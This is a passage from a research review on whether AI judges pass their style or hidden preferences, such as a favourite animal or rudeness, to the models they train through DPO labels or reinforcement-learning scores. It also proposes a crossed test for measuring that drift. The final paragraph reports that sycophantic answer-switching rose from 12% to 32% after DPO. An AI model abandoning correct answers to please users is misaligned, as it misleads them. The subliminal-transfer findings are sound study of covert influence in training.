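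The effect is strong for some pairs of judges and absent for others. With Mistral as the student, the average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with the Qwen students. When the team mixed the judge's text with text from other sources, the score rose with the judge's share, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the text. It was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, newer relatives of the two models that wrote the text, and 2.8% when the judges were older relatives. Mathematics questions produced the least leakage, and writing and programming produced more, as one would expect if style matters most when no single answer is clearly right.

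The team then compared three ways of learning from GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral as the student:

| How the student learned | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the judge's choices | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers in the prompt, with no further training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The first two rows may not show the separate strengths of the text route and the verdict route, because the paper doesn't say who wrote the answers that the judges compared for DPO. It says only that the team sampled two for each UltraFeedback prompt. If the student wrote them, the experiment tests the verdict route. If they came from UltraFeedback's own pool, they could include text by GPT-4, a relative of GPT-4o, and by Google's earlier chatbot Bard, a forerunner of Gemini. The experiment would then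 test both routes at once, and some of the 5.2% could come from copied text.

The students also differed in their earlier training. The team fine-tuned the DPO student on data they describe as human-written before applying DPO, whereas the students in the first row were base models trained directly on the judge's answers. A fairer comparison would have given both the same earlier training.

The low score also doesn't show that DPO itself blocks the inheritance of style. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained one policy by fine-tuning on reasoning written by several families of models, and another by DPO with the same reasoning as the preferred answers. When a Gemini model judged which of four families each policy's reasoning matched, it favoured the right family 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often for the DPO policy. If DPO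 students in *Preference Leakage* inherited less style, it was probably because their data contained less of the judge's text, or none.

The 5.2% may not differ reliably from zero. Li and colleagues tested statistical significance only for fine-tuning. They found that scores varied little when measurements were repeated. But rewording the judges' instructions moved the Arena-Hard score from −1.5% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and Llama, and from 28.7% to 38.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini. These changes are comparable in size to the whole DPO effect.

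A low score for DPO is surprising in one respect. Each DPO student was trained to satisfy one of the judges, so it should do better under that judge than under the other, regardless of how it writes. If the two students trained on the same pairs of answers and differed only in the labels, a reliably positive score would be evidence of an imprint, but not of drift toward the judge.

### Style in the students' answers

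Li's team also tested more directly whether the students trained on text had inherited something recognisable. They fine-tuned BERT to tell which of three students had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. The judges did much worse when asked to recognise their own students. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown a single answer, and 30% to 52% of the time when asked to pick their student's answer from two, where guessing would give 50%.

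The comparison isn't quite fair, because BERT had trained on thousands of examples of the students' writing and the judges had seen none. But it suggests that a judge can favour its student's answers without being able to identify them. BERT's accuracy also shows only that the students differ from one another, not that they resemble their teachers.

To test whether style caused the favouritism, the team had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers before the judges saw them. One version removed stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm, another removed formatting, and a third changed the wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. The table gives the leakage score for each pair of judges.

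| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style or formatting cut the score by almost half. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell by less than a quarter, and changing the wording made hardly any difference. This is reasonable evidence that the judges responded partly to how the answers were written. However, every rewritten answer also took on some of Qwen's style, which would make any two students more alike. The experiment had no control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing anything in particular, so the rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop. The judges also still showed much of their favouritism after each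 change, perhaps because the students had learned what their teachers tend to include as well as how they phrase it.

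## Experiments in which only the judge's verdicts reach the model

To test whether a judge's verdicts alone can pass on its style, researchers have to keep the judge's text out of training. Two studies from 2026 do this by adapting an experiment on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour the same animal, even when the lists had been filtered. The effect was stronger when the two models had the same architecture.

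That is still the text route, because the second model learned to reproduce the first model's text. In the newer studies, the policy writes all the lists and the judge only evaluates them. The lists can't mention the trait, so if the policy acquires it, the trait must have come from the judge's verdicts.

### Picking among lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the policy and another as the judge. A typical prompt gave the policy three numbers and asked for up to ten more. The policy wrote five lists for each prompt, and the team measured how probable each list was under the judge, first with a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas and then with an ordinary one. A list's score was

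score = log P(list, with the animal prompt) − log P(list, with the ordinary prompt)

Suppose one list has a log-probability of −40.0 under the animal prompt and −40.6 under the other prompt, while a second list has −35.0 and −34.8. The first scores +0.6 and the second −0.2, so the first wins, although the judge assigns the second a higher probability under both prompts. The subtraction removes the judge's general preference for some lists over others and leaves only the effect of the animal prompt.

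For each prompt, the highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the preferred lists, trained it on the pairs with DPO, or did both in turn. As a control, they trained a second copy with the labels swapped, to favour the lowest-scoring lists. If the judge's choices passed on its preference, the two copies' favourite animals should diverge, whereas any unrelated effect of training on number lists should change both copies in the same way.

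The team asked each trained model 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal and computed a preference score from the probabilities of the answers. The first three columns of results give the gap in this score between the normal and swapped copies. The last column gives the gap from a control model for models trained, as in the original experiment, on lists written by an animal-loving model.

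| Judge's animal | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Text from the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 12.13 | 1.40 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.48 | 4.64 |

For cats and lions, DPO produced a far larger gap than the biased model's text did, but the comparison is uneven because the swapped DPO copy was pushed in the opposite direction. Compared with a control model whose judge had no favourite animal, the normal DPO copy gained 5.47 for cats, 9.51 for lions and 0.29 for pandas. By this measure, training on verdicts had nearly as much effect as training on text for cats, much more for lions and hardly any for pandas. A second round of training, on new lists from the trained models, widened the gap under fine-tuning for all three animals but narrowed it under DPO.

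The team also counted how often the normal copy gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped copy did. With DPO, this happened on 96% of the questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. If there were no effect, it would happen on about 50%. The published margins of error reflect only the number of questions. The team trained one normal and one swapped copy on each set of pairs, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

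### Asking the judge to choose

Magistrali and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, since judges don't normally compare a text's probability under two system prompts. They showed the judge two lists and asked which better reflected its inner preferences. They measured the probabilities the judge gave to the two possible answers, M and I, with the lists in both orders, and chose the list with the higher average probability. Lee and colleagues used a similar method to collect AI feedback on summaries.

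The intended effect disappeared when the judge's favourite animal came only from a system prompt. The normal copy favoured that animal more than the swapped copy did on 34% of questions for pandas, 12% for lions and none for cats. The team took this as a sign that such judging resists subliminal transfer. But the 0% for cats means that the swapped copy favoured cats more on every question, which isn't the same as no effect. The judge's choices may have followed some feature of the lists that happened to push the policy away from cats, or the two copies may have differed by chance.

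Some transfer returned when the judge had already been trained to have the preference. When that judge was also given the system prompt, the normal copy came out ahead on 84% of questions for lions and 62% for pandas, but still only 2% for cats. These preliminary results make the large DPO effects a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary judge's choices.

### Scores during reinforcement learning

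In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a preference could also pass through scores given during training. They used GRPO to train two small policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. In the main experiment, the judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a favourite animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimal places. The reward for each list was its log-probability under the judge, except that any list that contained one of the animals' names or broke the format received the lowest reward in its group.

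Kim and Choi didn't subtract a neutral judge's score. The reward therefore included everything the judge found probable in a list, which could change the policy in ways unrelated to the animal. To isolate the animal's effect, they trained policies in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but with judges that favoured different animals. For each policy they computed a preference gap, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions about favourites. The measure of transfer was

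S = ½ × [change in the gap under the first judge − change in the gap under the second judge]

The second policy is necessary because a judge can leave an imprint on a policy that doesn't drift toward the judge. Over eight pairs of runs with Llama and number lists, the gap in favour of sloths fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under a lemur judge. S is half the difference, or 0.09, so training under the sloth judge did make the policy favour sloths more than training under the lemur judge did. But both policies moved toward lemurs, and someone who saw only the policy trained under the sloth judge, before and after training, would have concluded that its judge favoured lemurs.

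The experiment had 48 cells, each a combination of policy, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two because too many of the starting model's lists broke the rules, and trained 8 to 28 pairs of policies in each of the other 46. They established transfer in 17 cells at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in twenty such findings is expected to be false. All 17 went in the judge's direction, and six involved only numbers. An eighteenth narrowly missed the 5% level.

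Early on, the policy in one of the 17 cells had written words that suggest a slug, one of the two animals, such as "squishy" and "gooey". The other sixteen or more remain established without that cell. The effects are small. The average S in the eighteen cells was 0.035, which means the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between paired policies.

To check that the reward caused the transfer, Kim and Choi split it into the average of the two judges' scores and half the difference between them. They then retrained eight pairs of policies in each of two cells using only the average. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the policies moved about as far from the starting model as before. Paired policies trained on identical rewards should differ only by chance, so this drop is expected if policies pick up the preference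 through the scores. The result rules out a hidden flaw in the pairing, but only for these two cells, where transfer was unusually strong.

The main reason for caution is that the reward was a likelihood score, not an opinion the judge had been asked for. Kim and Choi found that replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed values from lowest to highest made no detectable difference in the same two cells, so a ranking was enough. But that ranking still came from probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a judge's stated ranking would also transfer the preference to the model.

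### Four stages between judge and policy

Transfer wasn't established in most of the cells, and Kim and Choi explain why by dividing the process into four stages. The first two come from an approximation for a single training step:

S ≈ learning rate × Σ d × k

The sum is over the lists in that step. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' scores after GRPO standardises them within the group. The other factor, k, is how much the policy's preference gap would change if training made that list slightly more likely.

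Suppose an elephant judge gives a list a standardised score of 1.3 and a tiger judge gives it 1.1, so d is 0.1. The list contributes 0.2 toward elephants if k is 2, but 0.2 toward tigers if k is −2, even though the elephant judge scored it higher. The average score of 1.2 cancels out of S but still changes both policies.

The first stage, emission, tests whether the judges' favourite animals affect their scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, the effect was larger than the variation among judges with the same favourite. For invented words, the judges tended to favour strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, naming an animal in the prompt shifted the judge's preference toward larger or smaller numbers, but the shift was unrelated to the animal's real size.

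These effects came largely from naming the animal in the prompt, not from the judge liking it. Changing "You love" to "You hate" mostly preserved a judge's preference for numbers of certain sizes. Six cells were trained with three versions of the prompt. Transfer toward the named animal appeared in five cells when the judge was told it loved the animal, three when told it hated the animal, and two when told only that it had read about it. Other judges, fine-tuned on comparisons that always named both animals, reliably preferred the intended animal in new comparisons but produced no transfer toward it in the three cells tested. A judge's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the judge's scores.

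The second stage is absorption, which is whether the lists a judge favours move the policy toward the judge's animal. Kim and Choi measured this as the correlation between d and k in lists from the starting model. Averaged over several versions of each judge, absorption correlated with S at 0.49 across 35 cells, so it predicts transfer moderately well. It can also be negative, as it was for the elephant and tiger pair with Llama, number lists and prompted judges (−0.42). The estimate of S there was −0.04, though this wasn't statistically established. A reversal of this kind might explain the cat result from the DPO study, but nobody has tested that.

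In the third stage, transfer, these small pushes accumulate over 80 training steps. As the policy changes, it writes different lists and responds to them differently, so a helpful alignment between d and k may weaken or reverse. Differences between random seeds accounted for 96% to 98% of the variation in S for a given pair of animals, and Kim and Choi conclude that a single pair of runs gives almost no information about a cell. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact DPO figures for cats, lions and pandas.

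In the last stage, behaviour, the preference has to show in what the policy writes. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests. The difficulty was partly that the gap measured the animal's name in a fixed sentence, while answers could use other forms of the name. Training raised the probability of "Warbler" as a direct answer in one cell, but didn't change that of "Sloth" in another cell with twice the transfer.

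This last stage matters for any test of style because researchers with access to a model's probabilities may detect an influence that someone reading even a large sample of its answers would miss.

### Judges that favour rudeness

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits closer to style than a favourite animal. They used system prompts to tell one judge in each pair to value being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other to value being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Afterward, they measured how likely each policy was to describe its own manner with one adjective from the pair rather than the other.

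Each of the twelve cells had 40 pairs of runs. The table gives the average S at the end of training divided by its standard deviation across pairs. A positive figure means the policy moved toward the judge's trait relative to its partner. Statistically established results are in bold.

| Judge's trait (partner's trait) | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
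| Rude (polite) | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh (gentle) | +0.07 | +0.10 | **+0.95** | **+0.62** |
| Persuasive (neutral) | +0.10 | **+0.51** | **+0.42** | **−0.41** |

Four cells ended with established transfer toward the judge's trait and two with transfer away from it. Harshness passed to Qwen through both kinds of list, invented words and numbers. With invented words, the transfer of rudeness to Qwen was established partway through training but had faded by the end. With numbers, the policy whose judge valued rudeness ended up less inclined to call itself rude than its partner.

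These figures show how consistent the effects were across runs, so an effect of 0.95 standard deviations can still be a tiny change in behaviour if the standard deviation is small. The probabilities of the possible answers suggest that the judge's trait changed the policy's choice in at most about one in a hundred questions about its manner.

Before training, Kim and Choi measured emission and absorption in all twelve cells. The three with the weakest or most negative absorption, all with Llama, showed no transfer at any point. The other nine first moved in the direction their absorption predicted, but two later reversed. Such measurements could therefore help screen a judge before training, but they don't reliably predict where the policy will end up.

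The experiment also didn't test whether the policies wrote more rudely or harshly. A model can become more likely to call itself harsh without changing how it answers ordinary questions, so the result is evidence about self-description and only indirectly about style.

### How much of a judge's effect is its own

In the animal experiments, the effect shared by the two judges in a pair made up 96% to 99.6% of their total effect on the scores. The remaining 0.4% to 4% depended on which animal the judge favoured. The imbalance was smaller in the trained policies, but the shared movement still varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the movement due to the animal.

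A model's writing style may therefore change a lot during training even though very little of that change identifies the judge. Kim and Choi could isolate the small part that did only because they trained a second policy under another judge.

However, the figures of 96% to 99.6% apply to judges that are built from the same model, differ only in their favourite animal, and therefore agree about most things. Judges from different developers might differ much more, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much of GPT-4o's influence on a policy would be distinct from Gemini's.

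### Judges from another family

Kim and Choi also replaced the judges while keeping the policies, animals and training method the same. Qwen judged Llama's lists and Llama judged Qwen's in all 46 cells. The new judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals in 45 cells. The policies still changed during training, but no cell met the standard for established transfer.

A Llama judge and a Qwen judge that both favoured elephants over tigers showed this preference through different lists, and the differences in their scores were almost uncorrelated. The lists that one judge favoured because of the elephant prompt were therefore not the ones that would have moved the other model toward elephants.

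The judge's size mattered even within a model family. Kim and Choi tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families in eight cells where the original judges had produced transfer. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer, including the eight in which the judge was a larger model from the policy's own family. Sharing a developer apparently isn't enough for a hidden preference to pass from judge to policy through scores.

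The cross-family comparison did not establish transfer in any cell, but it may have had too few runs to do so. It used eight pairs of runs per cell, while every cell with established transfer in the main experiment had at least 16. The precision-weighted averages across all 46 cells are better evidence. S averaged 0.016 under the policies' own models and 0.002 under the other family's, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005 for the latter. Transfer between families was therefore much weaker, but a very small effect remains possible.

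The effect also appeared weakly where the judges had a visible cue in common. With invented words, judges from both families favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. Among ten Qwen cells with invented words, absorption under the Llama judge correlated with transfer at 0.84. This correlation did not appear reliably for numbers, where the two families had no common cue.

Hidden animal preferences failed to transfer between model families, which suggests that a judge from another family is unlikely to pass on traits that aren't visible in the text it scores. Style features such as headings, length and stock phrases are visible in the answers, so a judge that prefers headings can reward them directly, and the trained model can learn to use them without sharing the judge's internal structure. A formatting preference could therefore transfer between families even though the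 animal preferences didn't.

### Different judges scoring ordinary answers

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on visible features in *Judging the Judges*, a study of medical and scientific answers. They trained Qwen3 4B Base with GRPO five times, each time from the same starting model and with a different judge. The prompts and rubrics were also the same. Each judge read the policy's answer and a rubric, then returned only a whole-number rating. This setup is much closer to ordinary training than scoring lists by their probability.

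The resulting policies wrote answers of very different lengths. On 1,000 medical prompts, the starting model averaged 1,610 characters. The policy trained under Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,016, the one trained under DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 4,260, and the one trained under gpt-oss-120b averaged 4,742. Training under gpt-oss-120b therefore added more than twice as much text as training under Gemini. The true difference may be larger, because a length limit cut off nearly all the answers from the gpt-oss-120b policy.

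Here the judges' shared effect was far less dominant than in the animal experiments. But response length also depended heavily on the training method. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, responses averaged 3,869 characters after full training and 1,629 after LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. The LoRA average was almost the same as the starting model's. The medical results also appear to come from a single training run per judge, so chance may explain some of the differences between judges.

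Liu and colleagues studied answer quality and didn't compare the policies' writing with the judges', so these lengths can't show whether any policy came to write more like its judge.

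## Testing whether a model has drifted toward its judge

A test for drift toward the judge has to check whether each policy's writing has moved closer to its own judge's writing. Two other findings are easier to establish, but neither shows which way the policies moved. A classifier that can tell a trained policy's answers from the starting model's shows that training has changed the policy. If it can also tell apart policies trained under different judges, the judges may have had different effects. In the earlier example of the terse judge, the two policies were easy to tell apart, but the policy trained under the terse judge had moved away from that judge's writing in length.

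*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a clear change of style after training on a judge's verdicts. A small Qwen3 policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and the judge compared pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters. The policy then trained with DPO on 89 pairs for which the judge had given the same verdict twice. In blind comparisons on held-out prompts, the trained policy won 18 times, lost twice and tied four times. Its rate of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, and its rating for sounding like speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67. The policy wrote all the answers it trained on, so this is good evidence that verdicts alone can change a style. But the experiment used one judge's labels and didn't compare the policy's writing with that judge's, so it doesn't show whether the policy drifted toward the judge.

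### Designing the test

Drift can be measured by how much the policy's margin toward the judge (its closeness to the judge relative to the rest of the candidate pool) rises during training. This requires only answers from before and after training. To find out how much of the rise was due to this particular judge, researchers also need a policy trained by another judge.

The experiment trains two copies of the same starting model, one on judge A's verdicts and the other on judge B's. With DPO, both judges should label the same pairs of answers, so that the two training sets differ only in which answer is preferred. If the judges agree on 80% of the pairs, any systematic difference between the trained models has to come from the other 20%. With GRPO, the answers can't stay the same, because each model writes new ones as it changes, but researchers can still give both models the same prompts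 and training settings.

The judges also need identical instructions, preferably tested in several wordings. In one of Kim and Choi's experiments with number lists, the policy appeared to move away from elephants under a judge that loved them, but only with one of three wordings of the judge's system prompt that expressed the same preference. With only one wording, a researcher could mistake a quirk of the prompt for a property of the judge.

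A third copy of the starting model, trained on random labels, shows how much training changes the model when the labels follow no consistent preference. Researchers can also train a copy with one judge's labels flipped, as Magistrali and colleagues did. If the judge's choices cause the drift, flipping them should weaken the drift or reverse its direction.

After training, the starting model, the policies and both judges answer prompts that were not used in training. The judges should answer as ordinary assistants, because a model may write differently when it explains a verdict than when it answers a question. Researchers should also fix the candidate pool and the similarity measure's settings in advance. SCOUT's results depended heavily on how many patterns its filter dropped, so anyone who tried several filters could pick the one that gave the desired result.

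### A worked example

Call the policy trained by judge A "policy A" and the one trained by judge B "policy B". Suppose the margins are as follows:

| | Margin toward judge A | Margin toward judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Policy A | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Policy A's margin toward judge A, its own judge, rose from 0.10 to 0.35, an apparent drift of 0.25. But policy B's margin toward judge A also rose by 0.20, although judge A wasn't used to train it. Only 0.05 of policy A's drift therefore depends on having A as the judge instead of B. Policy B moved much further toward judge A than toward its own judge, so someone who had only policy B and the starting model would probably name the wrong judge.

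Even the 0.05 could be misleading. Judge A's verdicts might simply be more consistent, so that its policy moved further in a direction that both judges favour. In that case, policy A might be closer than policy B to both judges. The crossed contrast allows for this by making the same comparison for judge B and subtracting it:

crossed contrast = (policy A's margin toward A − policy B's margin toward A) − (policy A's margin toward B − policy B's margin toward B)

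= (0.35 − 0.30) − (0.22 − 0.26)

= 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09

If policy A's margin toward judge B had been 0.31 instead of 0.22, the contrast would have been zero. Policy A would then have been 0.05 closer than policy B to each judge, with no special closeness to its own judge.

The contrast adds the effects for two judges, so the average effect per judge is half the contrast, or 0.045. Kim and Choi's measure of transfer, S, has the same structure and includes the division by two. It uses a policy's preference for one animal over another, whereas the style test uses the difference between the two margins.

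The starting model's margins cancel out of the crossed contrast, so a positive contrast doesn't prove that either policy drifted toward its judge. Both policies might have moved away from both judges, each moving less far from its own, which would leave an imprint without drift. To conclude that there was judge-specific drift, researchers need both a rise in each policy's margin toward its own judge during training and a positive crossed contrast. With more than two judges, they can compare the average margin toward a policy's own judge with the average margin toward the others.

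### Repeating the test across seeds

A single pair of policies can produce a contrast of 0.09 by chance, since even two policies trained the same way end up slightly different. Researchers therefore need to train one policy under each judge with each of several random seeds. More held-out prompts make each policy's margin more precise, but they can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

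The size of that variation is hard to predict. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an earlier family of open models, gives benchmark results for supervised fine-tuning with different seeds. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, while the 70-billion-parameter model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. These benchmarks measure ability, and style might vary more or less across seeds.

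Suppose eight pairs of runs give contrasts of 0.09, 0.16, 0.04, 0.12, −0.02, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.09, with an average of 0.09. Exchanging the two policies in a pair would reverse the sign of its contrast. If it made no difference which judge had trained which policy, each contrast would be as likely to be negative as positive. The sign-flip test, which Kim and Choi used, works out the average for every possible combination of signs. With eight pairs there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and only four give an average at least as far from zero as the real one:

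p = 4 / 256 ≈ 0.016

A result this strong would therefore occur by chance less than 2% of the time. With five pairs, p can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all five contrasts are positive. The test needs at least six pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and detecting a small effect may take many more.

The test should count large negative averages, as well as large positive ones, as signs of the judge's influence. Some judges tend to choose other answers over their own, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Such a judge might push the model it trains away from the judge's own style.

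### Other explanations for a rise

Longer answers and heavier formatting can make a policy look more like many judges at once. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes how models trained on human feedback use more headings, lists and bold type than base models, and attributes this to raters' preference for well-organised prose. If both judges have the same preference, its effect largely cancels out of the crossed contrast. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined four judges and found that three preferred longer answers and one, Skywork, did not. If judge A rewards length and also writes long answers, while judge B does neither, the contrast might reflect only length.

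To check this, researchers can recalculate the contrast after removing the formatting and cutting all the answers to the same length. If the contrast disappears, the policy drifted toward its judge only in length and layout. Researchers can also train on pairs of similar length, but this changes the experiment by removing much of the effect the judge would have in ordinary training.

A total score can also stay the same while some stylistic habits grow stronger and others weaken. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their assistant versions on 24 stylistic features and found no significant difference in overall stylistic divergence, even though classifiers can easily tell a base model from its assistant version. Such offsetting changes could explain both results. Researchers should therefore report length, formatting and vocabulary separately as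 well as together.

A policy might also become more like its judge because both are becoming typical assistants. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, estimated how much of a change in writing is general in this way. They studied two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the model from each training stage write very short stories. They then measured how much more predictable each story was to the family's final model than to its base model. This measure rose during training, so the stories became more typical of the final model. However, repeating the measurement with the other family's models gave similar results for individual stories, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's.

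Subtracting the other family's result left about 68% of the difference between stages for OLMo-2 and 46% for Zephyr. These figures are rough, because a model assigns high probability to its own text, and text from the first and last stages was scored partly by the models that generated it. But they suggest that a general assistant style can account for about a third to over half of an apparent change. Including several unrelated assistants in a drift test's candidate pool removes some of this effect, and training a policy under a second judge removes more.

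Earlier training on the judge's text is harder to correct for. Subtracting the starting model's margin removes any existing resemblance, but the earlier training can also affect how the model changes later. If the starting model learned from judge A's answers, it will write some of its own in A's style. If both judges score those answers higher, the answers will become more common and both policies will drift toward A. The crossed contrast removes this shared drift. But judge A has more answers in its own style to reward than judge B does, so A's policy may drift further for that reason alone. The best remedy is a starting model that has learned from neither judge's family. Such models are rare because web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, so researchers may have to repeat the test with starting models that have different training histories.

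The pool of answers for DPO should likewise contain nothing written by the judges or related models. Otherwise policy A could learn judge A's style from winning answers that judge A wrote, and a positive contrast wouldn't show that verdicts alone can pass on a style. Running the test on two pools, with and without the judges' answers, would show how much those answers add to the contrast.

Finally, the policy might be moving toward a model that is missing from the candidate pool. Suppose judge A prefers the style of a newer model by the same developer, as GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-4's product descriptions. If the newer model isn't in the pool, the policy will seem to move toward A. The crossed contrast cancels most of the other candidates' influence, because their scores affect a policy's margins toward A and B equally, but it doesn't solve this problem. Researchers should also measure the distance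 to each judge's relatives, and calibrate all the scores against a fixed set of unrelated models. If the policy has moved furthest toward the newer model, the evidence supports drift toward the developer's style, not the judge's in particular.

### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have run the full crossed test on style. Kim and Choi's experiment comes closest in design, but it measured preferences and self-descriptions. Liu and colleagues' study of medical answers used more realistic judges, but it apparently had only one run per judge and didn't compare the results with the judges' writing.

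*RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether a reward model's bias toward style carries over to the policy trained with it. It compared four policies from the Tülu 2.5 series that had the same training data and settings but different reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset. The reward models that were better at choosing substance over style produced policies that relied less on style for their scores. Four policies are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result is what one would expect if policies learn what their reward models favor. It can't be evidence of drift toward a judge's prose, because these reward models produce only scores.

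An experiment in *Tulu 3* would have tested for drift with only a few additions. The team had five judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then used DPO to train a separate policy on each judge's labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, and the team chose GPT-4o as its judge largely for cost and convenience.

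Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in style. The experiment used three judges from one family and two from another, so it could have shown whether policies move toward the style of their judge's family. That would have required measuring the policies' margins, repeating the training with several seeds and leaving out the answers written by models related to the judges, such as GPT-4.

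### Preferences from raters in different countries

A related test uses human raters, because groups of people may also prefer different styles. An exploratory experiment used the PRISM collection of human feedback to train four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B with DPO. Each copy learned from about 600 preferences by raters in a single country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The conversations avoided political and other controversial topics.

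The researchers then tried to tell the American and British copies apart by their answers to 30 neutral prompts. A simple classifier using 22 features, such as sentence length and punctuation, was right 52.7% of the time, and its accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points between test sets. The classifier did barely better than always guessing "American", which would have been right 51.7% of the time because the American copy wrote 150 of the 290 answers.

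Three of the features did differ reliably when tested one by one. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. All three differences were small, and testing 22 features would produce about one such result by chance. It's also unclear whether the raters' tastes caused these differences, because the raters had held their own conversations, so the groups differed in their prompts and answers as well as their preferences. The researchers also apparently trained only one copy per country. A larger model or more preferences might have given a clearer result.

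The same experiment compared the copies' opinions with survey answers from the four countries. This comparison has the structure of a crossed test because it measures how close each copy is to every country. The researchers calculated each copy's similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three. The differences were +0.022 for the American copy, +0.021 for the British one, −0.033 for the Chilean one and −0.016 for the Mexican one.

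All four copies were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British copies would therefore have looked close to their raters' views whoever trained them, so their separate figures can't show that they adopted those views. Averaging the four results removes this bias, because each country then counts equally as a copy's own country and as a comparison. The average is −0.0015, which is no sign of movement toward the raters' opinions.

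### Tülu 3 and OLMo

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so outsiders can measure a model just before and just after it learned from a judge. Tülu 3 looks like a good candidate. The Allen Institute released versions from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning in which programs checked the answers. The judge for the DPO stage was GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

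However, GPT-4o also wrote much of the text that Tülu 3 learned from. For the fine-tuning stage, it wrote solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems and answers to about 30,000 prompts with precise instructions, which together make up more than a quarter of the 939,344 prompts used. Another 100,000 came from real users' conversations with GPT-4. The starting model for DPO had therefore already been trained on text from the judge and related models.

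GPT-4o was also one of the 22 outside models that supplied answers for the DPO stage. For most prompts, the team drew four models at random, so if each was equally likely, GPT-4o's answer was among the four about 18% of the time. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the pool, so its answers were probably preferred more often than rejected. If Tülu 3's margin toward GPT-4o rose during DPO, the cause could be GPT-4o's verdicts, its answers in the pool or habits that the policy had learned from it earlier. The released versions alone aren't enough to tell which.

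OLMo 3 Instruct avoids one of these problems. In the half of its DPO data judged by a GPT model, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 open models and wrote none itself. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used this data to trace a change in behaviour, measuring how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

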